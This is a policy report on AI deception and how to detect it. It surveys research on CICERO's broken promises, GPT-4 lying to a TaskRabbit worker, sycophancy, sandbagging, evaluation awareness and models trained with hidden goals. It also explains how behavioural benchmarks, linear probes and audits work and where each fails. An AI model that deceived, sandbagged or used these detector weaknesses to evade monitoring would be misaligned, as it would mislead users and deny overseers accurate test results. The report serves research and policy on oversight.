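# Policy Options for Detecting AI Deception

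## What counts as AI deception, and what has been proposed to detect it?

AI deception is behaviour by an AI system that regularly produces false beliefs in others and serves some outcome other than the truth. Researchers have reported it in programs that play poker and strategy games, and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It matters to governments because users may act on what a chatbot tells them, and because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A deceptive model could pass those tests without being safe. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which writes science briefs for the Secretary-General, warned in *AI Deception* that the tools for detecting and controlling such behaviour were not keeping pace with it.

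### A definition that leaves intention aside

The definition above follows *AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) that describes more than a dozen systems that had learned to mislead people or other programs. The version published in the journal *Patterns* (Park and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" for the sake of "some outcome other than the truth". This definition requires a pattern rather than a single wrong answer, and something other than accuracy has to explain the pattern, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text.

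Philosophers have traditionally defined lying more strictly, as saying something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener believe it. A regulator who applied that definition to software would first have to settle whether a neural network has beliefs and intentions, which philosophers dispute. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays in behaviour, can grant beliefs to a system whose behaviour is complex enough. Other theorists also require internal representations of a particular kind. Park and colleagues lean towards functionalism, but their test does not depend on it, because they ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

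One of their examples shows why this is useful. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding whatever human reviewers approved of when they watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to have a grip. The system did not need to represent the reviewers to learn this, but its behaviour still gave them a false belief, and their approval reinforced that behaviour.

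*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition. A system sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the system an actual or potential gain, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief differs from the system's own. The last condition depends on the system's beliefs, although Chen and colleagues say they presuppose no mental states. Park and colleagues' looser wording is easier for an official to apply on this point, but it sets no threshold for "systematic".

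### Errors, flattery and deepfakes

A chatbot that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made an honest error, often called a hallucination. An invented citation may also impress the user, however, which makes error hard to distinguish from deception. Chen and colleagues suggest calling a falsehood deceptive if observation shows that it grows more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, that it recurs in similar contexts, and, through controlled experiments, that it changes what recipients believe and do. The distinction matters because developers can reduce errors with better data and calibration, whereas deception calls for adversarial testing and outside oversight.

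Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right, is harder to classify. Both surveys count it as deception. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2022), who gave language models a short biography of a user and then a political question. The models tended to give the opinion that someone with that background would probably hold, and larger models did so more. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will not call this deception, because the model may not represent its answer as false. Whatever it is called, there is a good case for treating it separately in policy, because an auditor can detect it by asking the same question under different biographies and comparing the answers, while a similar comparison may not expose a model that hides an ability from its testers.

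Deepfakes fall outside the definition because a person decides to deceive and uses the AI system as a tool. The remedies therefore concern the person and the marking of the content. The two categories can overlap, since a fraudster can exploit a model's learned skill at misleading people. Park and colleagues list fraud and election tampering among the risks for that reason.

It also matters whom the system misleads. A user who discovers the deception can complain or stop using the product, but a tester who misses it approves the release. Park and colleagues cite a study of simulated evolution in which the experimenters removed any variant that replicated too fast during testing. The surviving programs replicated slowly during the test and quickly outside it. Disclosure laws protect users by requiring companies to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. California's frontier AI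 law, SB 53, covers some cases of a model deceiving its own developer, which the developer must report as "critical safety incidents".

### CICERO

The best-documented early case comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, a system that combined a language model with strategic reasoning and beat human experts. Meta said it had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful". It had used a "truthful" subset of its game data and trained the system to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

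Park and colleagues read the transcripts of the games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised England support there. After England accepted, CICERO told Germany: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him" (quoted in Park and O'Gara's 2023 summary of the survey). CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

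In this game, CICERO made its plan with Germany before its promise to England. The order matters because one of CICERO's developers had argued that every message matched what the system planned at the time, so a broken promise would only reflect a change of plan. England formed a false belief that helped CICERO win, which was the system's goal. Park and colleagues found other cases, including one in which CICERO went offline for ten minutes and, when a player asked about it, said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

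The evidence is limited because Park and colleagues report "numerous" deceptions but print only a handful, and they don't say how often CICERO misled its partners per game or per promise. *Diplomacy* also rewards betrayal, as its players know. The case is relevant to policy because Meta had described the system as honest in *Science*, a leading scientific journal, and the reviewers had accepted that description. Outsiders could contest it because Meta had released the game logs.

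### Role-play and over-interpretation

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, object to describing a language model as a deceiver at all. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next, given the words so far. To make a chatbot, a developer places a hidden description of a helpful assistant before the user's text, and the model continues in that character. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If it generates its final answer a second time, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. They argue that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", and that if nothing behind the character holds a belief, nothing there can deliberately deceive.

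The argument applies most directly to a model before fine-tuning, the case Shanahan and colleagues discuss. It fits CICERO less well, because Meta combined the language model with a strategic reasoning system. Park and colleagues reply that the argument changes little, since a system can learn to adopt deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly, and the person dealing with it forms the same false belief. Shanahan and colleagues nearly concede this, writing that the distinction "starts to look a little moot" when role-play has real effects, through a user or through tools such as email. Consumer law can prohibit a misleading label regardless of the manufacturer's state of mind, and a rule on AI systems could likewise depend on effects.

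A second objection is more troublesome because it concerns the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those experiments produced famous anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar problems in AI research: striking examples with no count of how often they occur, experiments without control conditions, and descriptions of models as knowing or wanting things that the results do not support.

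Researchers disagree about how much human prompting contributed to one well-known case. During tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model told a worker on the TaskRabbit website that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it. Park and colleagues acknowledged that the model received hints but insisted that no evaluator steered it into lying. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the extent of the prompting remains unknown because the prompts and transcript are not public.

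They also question what staged scenarios can show. Researchers often give a model one goal, let it discover a reason to pursue another, and report the resulting conflict as scheming. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also informed that a second is better, might waver in the same way without causing concern. A model may also be playing a role the scenario suggests, in which case its behavior there doesn't show how it would act elsewhere.

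Pointing to effects answers the role-play objection fairly well, but it doesn't answer this one. If anything, it raises the standard of proof, because applying a rule based on effects requires knowing how often the effect occurs outside a contrived test, and compared with what. Summerfield and colleagues ask that reports of alarming behaviour state how often it occurred and under what circumstances, and say they want stronger methods because they take the risk seriously. It seems right for legislators to ask for the same information, though this leaves open what they should do while the measurements are still poor.

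### What detectors examine

A detector is any method that labels a system's output or behaviour as deceptive or not. It can use evidence such as the model's final answer, its chain of thought and its activations. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model often writes out before it answers or acts. An overseer can read it, although researchers dispute how closely it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Activations are the numbers computed inside a model as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as dishonesty from them.

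Every detector makes mistakes. A false positive is an honest case that the detector flags as deceptive, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags.

Tests of a model have their own difficulties. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test, which may change its behaviour. The evidence for it needs careful reading: in one study models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and Summerfield and colleagues observe that sorting other conversations is not the same as recognising one's own situation. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it would not go into use if it answered more than half of its questions correctly. It did worse than without that instruction, and its chain of thought stated the need to underperform. (Park and colleagues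 use the word differently, for worse answers to users who seem less educated.)

Much of the legislation applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws define these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training.

### The first proposals

Park and colleagues asked governments for three things, the largest of which was regulation, and asked researchers for better ways to make models honest. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, sorted systems into four levels of risk, with a ban on the highest and special duties for the next. Park and colleagues wanted any system capable of deception to count as high-risk or unacceptable by default. A developer would have to test the system regularly for deceptive behaviour, give regulators technical documentation before release, keep automatic logs, flag incidents and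 maintain backup systems that could correct it. The developer could not release the system until reliable safety tests had shown it to be trustworthy. They also applied this to game-playing systems, arguing that the underlying research could spread, and suggested that an ethics board might have steered Meta towards a cooperative game.

The paper's survey finds that language models in general can deceive, so the proposal's default would cover nearly every chatbot and give a regulator little help in deciding which ones deserve attention. The proposal also makes release depend on reliable tests, but the paper describes existing methods of detecting deception as preliminary.

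The second request was for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot and to mark AI-generated images and video, perhaps with a thick red border. Since malicious users can strip such marks, Park and colleagues also proposed statistical watermarks, company databases of past outputs and digital signatures for human work. Park and O'Gara pointed to California's existing law as a model. These measures usefully tell people what they are dealing with, but they don't reveal whether it is misleading them. A notice that CICERO was a program would have exposed its excuse about the girlfriend as false, but would not have protected England's position in the North Sea.

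Finally, they asked for public money for detection research. Some detection methods test a model's behaviour from the outside, for instance by asking the same question in different words and checking whether the answers are consistent. A deceptive model can still answer consistently, and Park and colleagues warn that training a model against such checks might make it a more consistent liar. Other methods look for a mismatch between a model's output and its internal representation of what is true. These methods test for honesty, which requires outputs to match internal representations, rather than truthfulness, which only requires outputs to be true. The difference matters because a model with a more accurate picture of the world may be both more truthful and better able to deceive. Critics had already questioned the reliability of early "AI lie detectors" by 2023, but how well later ones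 perform has to be tested separately.

In 2007, Tshilidzi Marwala and Evan Hurwitz watched a poker-playing program learn to bluff without being instructed to. Marwala proposed ways to detect AI deception in *A Culture of Ethical AI Research Can Counter Dangerous Algorithms*, a short opinion piece published by United Nations University in February 2024. One was anomaly detection, which compares a system's conduct with its usual pattern and would, for example, flag a trading program that suddenly took more or less risk than usual. He also suggested monitoring response times and changes in how a system gathers data. The article reports no trial of these ideas. Anomaly detection also needs a baseline of honest behaviour, so it would miss a system that routinely misleads people.

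Marwala's second remedy was explainability, which would let people inspect a system's reasoning and hold it to account. He acknowledged that deep learning, the dominant technique, is not yet easy to explain, that more accurate systems tend to be less transparent, and that fully disclosing a system's aims may sometimes defeat its purpose. He expected an arms race between detectors and deceptive systems, and wanted researchers and developers to build a culture of responsibility and human oversight for both.

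His most lasting contribution may be raising three questions that Park and colleagues largely passed over: who can be trusted with the power to detect deception, who decides what counts as suspicious, and how to keep false positives from obstructing legitimate work. A developer that runs its own detector has a commercial interest in finding no deception, while a government agency may lack access to the model or have purposes of its own. The article leaves these questions to further research and policy.

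Two years later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board still found that text analysis, black-box testing and internal inspection could each help, but that none was enough alone. It called for shared evaluation standards and closer international cooperation. Current proposals fall into three groups. The first would improve detectors through research funding, common standards and wider access to models. The second would open systems and their developers to inspection through explanations, readable reasoning and requirements to publish or report test results. The third covers who is accountable for deception that detectors miss, and how developers, governments and researchers should check one another.

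## How well can current tools detect deception?

Besides reading the chain of thought, researchers look for deception mainly with behavioural tests and probes. Behavioural tests compare a model's answers under pressure with its apparent beliefs. They work on any model that answers questions, including those that companies sell only through an online interface, while probes need access to the model's internals.

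### Contradictions under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from honest errors by comparing a model's answers with each other. Each of its 1,500 test cases pairs a factual proposition, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. People wrote the prompts by hand and set many of them in ordinary work, such as drafting a press statement.

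The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement. They then ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A second language model translates every answer into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts a belief it expressed consistently without pressure. A model that wrongly thinks the poverty rate was 8%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If the model evades the question, or its answers without pressure are inconsistent, the example doesn't count as a lie.

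Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, and none of the leading models gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a developer can't count on honesty improving with scale. To check the automated verdicts, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the verdict in 86.4% of them. Disagreement in about one case in seven is unlikely to change the order of models 36 points apart, but it could easily change whether a model meets a legal limit on lying.

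MASK counts only outright falsehoods, so it misses models that mislead by leaving something out. The percentages are also out of date, since the newest models in the study came out in early 2025.

### Deception over a long project

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model behaves when it has to deal with the consequences of its earlier statements. One model plays an employee working through 14 connected tasks for a startup, from estimating the market to planning the launch. A second model plays the manager, allows up to three attempts at each task and keeps a running score of its trust in the employee. Random events add pressure, such as survey data going missing or investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks. A third model then audits the whole record, marking each exchange as deceptive or not, naming the type of deception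 and grading its severity from 0 to 4.

Each of 11 models went through the project 20 times. The share of exchanges the auditor flagged ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, with GPT-4o at 63.7%. Fabrication was the most common type of deception. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the interview round it was citing. Gemini responded that it had "internalized" the requirement but kept citing incorrectly.

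The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive exchanges when it read the whole record than when it saw only the step after each event, and some of the additional cases came several turns after the event. Xu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o deceived in only 29.3% of cases on an earlier benchmark, which they take as evidence that short tests miss a good deal of deception. But the two tests use different scenarios and criteria, which weakens the comparison.

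The rates call for more caution than MASK's. Xu and colleagues don't establish what the working model believed before each statement, so an invented market figure might be an honest mistake. The verdicts also come from a language model applying a rubric, although the researchers compared them with human judgments. The design seems more useful for showing auditors where to look, such as in the turns after a setback, than for certifying how deceptive a model is.

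### When a model recognises the test

Both studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Suppose a model would lie in 40% of real cases, but recognises half of the test scenarios as tests and answers those honestly. The measured rate would then be 20%. A test can also overstate the rate, if a model treats a staged scenario as fiction and tells a lie it wouldn't tell a real user.

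In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for signs of this in MASK. They showed several Google models the background instructions from MASK's scenarios, along with instructions that businesses and other users had actually written, and asked whether such instructions were likely to occur in real use. All the models except Gemma, the smallest, judged most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than the real instructions, and larger and newer models generally judged them the least plausible. When asked to guess the most probable job of the person behind a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

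One scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini surrounded its denial with stage directions, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK's procedure would label the reply a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation to be real.

These results show that models can often identify a test when asked. They don't measure how often a model notices unprompted, partway through a test, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their question was a strong hint. Without that rate, nobody can correct an honesty score for test recognition, or even tell whether to raise or lower it. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o deceived more as pressure rose from low to high, then less at the most extreme level, where it tended to open with a statement about being honest and reliable. Such a dramatic emergency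 may have looked like a test, although Xu and colleagues didn't investigate this explanation.

### How a probe works

A probe might avoid some of these difficulties, because it doesn't rely on the model giving itself away in its answers. At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) corresponds to a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

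score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training finds weights that give dishonest text a high score and honest text a low one.

Most recent studies use a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes it in detail. Researchers take a sentence stating a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert it as if the model had written it. They do this once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the sentence is identical, the probe has to rely on differences in the model's internal state. The researchers record the activations for every token except the last five, since the end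 of the sentence would show whether the statement was true. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting data into two classes, to find the weights that best predict which instruction the model received. About 200 facts are enough to train the probe.

To apply the probe to a new reply, researchers score each token and average the scores, as in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025). They usually set the threshold for flagging a reply by running the probe on honest replies and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed, which fixes the false positive rate at 1% for replies of that kind. The detection rate is the share of deceptive replies that score above that threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more deceptive replies.

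Many papers summarise performance across all thresholds with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Apollo's probe, trained only on simple facts, reached an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately failed a test. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. At that rate, a monitor misses about one lie in four, rather than at most one in 25 as the original figure implied.

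Natarajan and colleagues found that the recipe's results also depend heavily on the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. Across the 2,000 probes they trained, wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of facts accounted for less than 3% each. Apollo's wording gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of test cases. On one part of MASK it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best wording for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked after seeing the results, so that figure is a ceiling. They conclude that a company should decide which kinds of deception it is worried about and train probes for those. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, is small and old by 2026 standards, and larger models have since given better results.

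A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false positives are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims by AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the researchers allowed it to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. An official who reads that a detector is "98% accurate" would do well to ask what share of deception it catches at a stated false positive rate.

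### Which cases count as deceptive?

All of these figures depend on someone having labeled the test cases as honest or deceptive, because otherwise nobody can count how many deceptive cases a detector caught. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet do this with confidence for the cases that matter most, in which a model strategically misleads people to achieve a goal. One of them, Chughtai, had worked on Apollo's probe, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project.

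One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. In an earlier study, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model may be responding out of habit, without representing Alice's beliefs, and a detector that works on it might fail on a model that plans around what people believe. To tell the two apart, researchers must change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes with them, which takes a separate investigation for each case.

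Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. In MASK's scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its false statement about its identity was sincere, and a detector would be right not to flag it. A test set that labelled the statement as a lie would count this as an error.

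Researchers have tried three ways around this problem. The first is to look for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such examples are easier to collect, but researchers still need evidence of what the model believes. The second is to use cases where the chain of thought states a plan to deceive. Those labels are clear for current models, but any deception the chain of thought doesn't mention is labelled honest, and a detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise only open admissions. The third is to train a model to deceive, which again raises the doubt about whether the model is deceiving or acting out of habit. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method can expose.

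Defining deception by its effects doesn't help much with probes, because a probe detects something about the model's internal state, and the labels have to describe that state accurately.

### Models trained to lie

Apollo's probe did well on models whose prompts gave them instructions or strong incentives to deceive. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training would be a harder case. Liars' Bench, a collection of test cases that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers both kinds of model. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like Apollo's did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings, as did an older method that analyses a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions.

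Cooney and colleagues suspected that the test cases were partly to blame. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying. So they built 13 of their own. One of these believes that the user is female. When it translates a sentence into French, it uses feminine word endings and gives the reason in its chain of thought, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. The belief affects an unrelated task, which is reasonable evidence that the denial is a lie.

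Researchers tested four detectors, first on 31 models that had been prompted to lie about trivia. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All four detectors worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging because the little earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. The results were much worse on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. For the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought, median balanced accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the test favored it because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They concluded that detectors can't yet support a claim such as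 95% confidence that a model lacks a particular goal, though they may still be useful to an auditor as one source of evidence among several.

Four months later, part of that finding was out of date. In *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, far more than earlier studies had used. In nearly all of them, the text shows whether the model has said something false, for example by including the result a tool has just returned, which avoids much of the argument about belief. Two of their four types of probe also combine information from many layers and tokens. To check an agent, the researchers add a question after each action, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They insert "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers and compare the probe's scores for the two.

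The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of these scenarios. The strongest language models that monitored only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. Of the steps taken after the agent had begun its secret task, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged a share 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. The comparison leaves out some of the most capable monitors, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because the provider's safeguards blocked too many requests.

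Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them built by Cooney's team. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models and just over 0.80 for the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender. On Chinese models that made false statements about politically sensitive subjects, every probe scored at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. Probes are therefore no longer close to useless against trained lying.

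It is harder to say how much probes have improved, because balanced accuracy and AUROC are different measures and because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the clearer cases, in which a monitor reading the chain of thought agreed with the label. On the hidden-goal models, a much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. This method compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the follow-up question. The researchers also set the 1% threshold using the same data they used for scoring, whereas a company has to set its threshold before it sees the cases.

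The remaining failures matter especially for safety testing. The worst result, an AUROC of 0.63, was for a model that sandbags on mathematics questions, and it rose to 0.93 only when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Another model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version, at a similar false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may not in any useful sense believe that it has the goal. An auditor who questions a model in one setting could then get a reassuring result that is little evidence of how the model behaves in another.

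All the models probed have publicly available weights. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed commercial model unless its developer gives them access.

### Auditing games

These studies score a detector on cases whose answers the researchers already know. An auditor has to judge an unfamiliar model, and two projects have tried to measure how well auditors do this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, had a red team prepare five models for an opposing team to audit. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the organisers prove that the models had the ability. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

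The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase it spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and judged one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every harmless model, and the only model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team found their scores hard to interpret and didn't trust them enough.

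In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from a test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on it. This exposed the model the team had recommended. But some harmless models also improved, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The final tally was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training as a precaution, to remove any sandbagging without first establishing that it exists.

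Two sandbaggers and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly, which may have made it harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident. Still, the game shows that a competent team can be confidently wrong in both directions, and the weak result on the mathematics sandbagger suggests that the 2026 probes haven't solved the problem.

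Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) scaled up the exercise enough to compare tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

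The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write a variety of text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the group of models that was easiest to audit, but made little difference or lowered it for the others. Adjusting a model's activations to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

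Some tools gave useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The blue team's distrust of its probes looks like a human version of the same gap. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might close some of it, but a government that pays for better detectors should probably expect to pay for learning to use them too.

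### False alarms when deception is rare

In most of the tests above, a large share of the cases were deceptive. FAR.AI's training set, for example, is exactly half deceptive. Deception is likely to be far rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms.

Suppose that a company examines 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, with a detector that catches 95% of deception and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 9,999. Of 10,094 flags in total, fewer than 1% are right. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the detector would flag about 100 honest transcripts, and about half of the flags would be right. In general, if d is the base rate, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

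share of flags that are right = dt / (dt + (1 − d)f)

When deception is rare, the result depends mostly on how f compares with d. The table adds two cases to the example. The first is a detector with the weaker detection rate from *AgentDecept*, assuming the detector's error rates apply to whole transcripts. In the second, a tenth of the transcripts are deceptive, as might happen in a staged test.

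| Deceptive transcripts per million | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The same detector's alarms are right nine times out of ten in the staged test but less than once in a hundred in ordinary use. False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because monitors often check every step. If an honest agent takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be an obstacle to using their probes in practice.

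A false positive rate of 0.01% would help a great deal but is difficult to demonstrate. By a standard statistical rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent honest cases with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. The cases labeled honest must also be honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their data are wrong, which is 74 times the 0.01% rate.

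For these reasons, an automatic penalty, such as a fine or forced suspension whenever a detector flags a transcript, would be hard to defend. In the main example it would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100, and with the much better detector it would still be wrong about half the time. Penalising a company for its total number of flags wouldn't solve the problem either, because a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.01% would add 100 flags, as many as there are deceptive transcripts.

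A detector can make far more errors and still be useful for triage, where its flags only decide which transcripts people read. Reviewers would read 10,094 transcripts instead of a million and would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would take that person less than a week. Marwala's question of who decides what counts as suspicious is therefore partly about who sets the threshold and who pays for the reviewers.

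Triage also works only if a reviewer can tell whether a flag is right. If an agent reports that its tests passed, the reviewer can check the log. But if a model denies having a hidden goal, the transcript may contain nothing to check the denial against, so the flag can justify little beyond further investigation.

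## How could governments get better detection tools?

Governments could fund research on detectors, supply the models and records researchers need to test them, set a performance standard, give outsiders access to closed models, or require developers to run a detector. Requiring developers to run one would make sense only if the other measures had produced a detector worth using.

### Public research money

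In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of tasks for federal agencies. One task was a research programme on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and resistance to attack. According to the plan, as quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

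The White House gave the job to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. Its partners are the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. In January 2026 they met eight frontier developers and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to choose research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting agenda, lists 15 problems for university teams.

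Several of DARPA's 15 problems bear on deception. Many interpretability methods show only that a feature inside a model was correlated with a decision, but an auditor needs to know what caused the decision. Automating the explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. Capable agents may also game a test once they learn they are being tested, so DARPA wants tests that keep changing and deliberately disturb the system. Still, none of the 15 problems is specifically about detecting deception, and a programme designed around military needs may have other priorities.

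DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information to universities, describes several awards a year, each providing $750,000 to $3 million or more for a project of up to a year. The agency expects participants to share what they produce, preferably under open-source licences, which would let regulators use any resulting detectors. It also expects to limit key researchers to US citizens and permanent residents, although much of the recent work on detectors comes from Britain.

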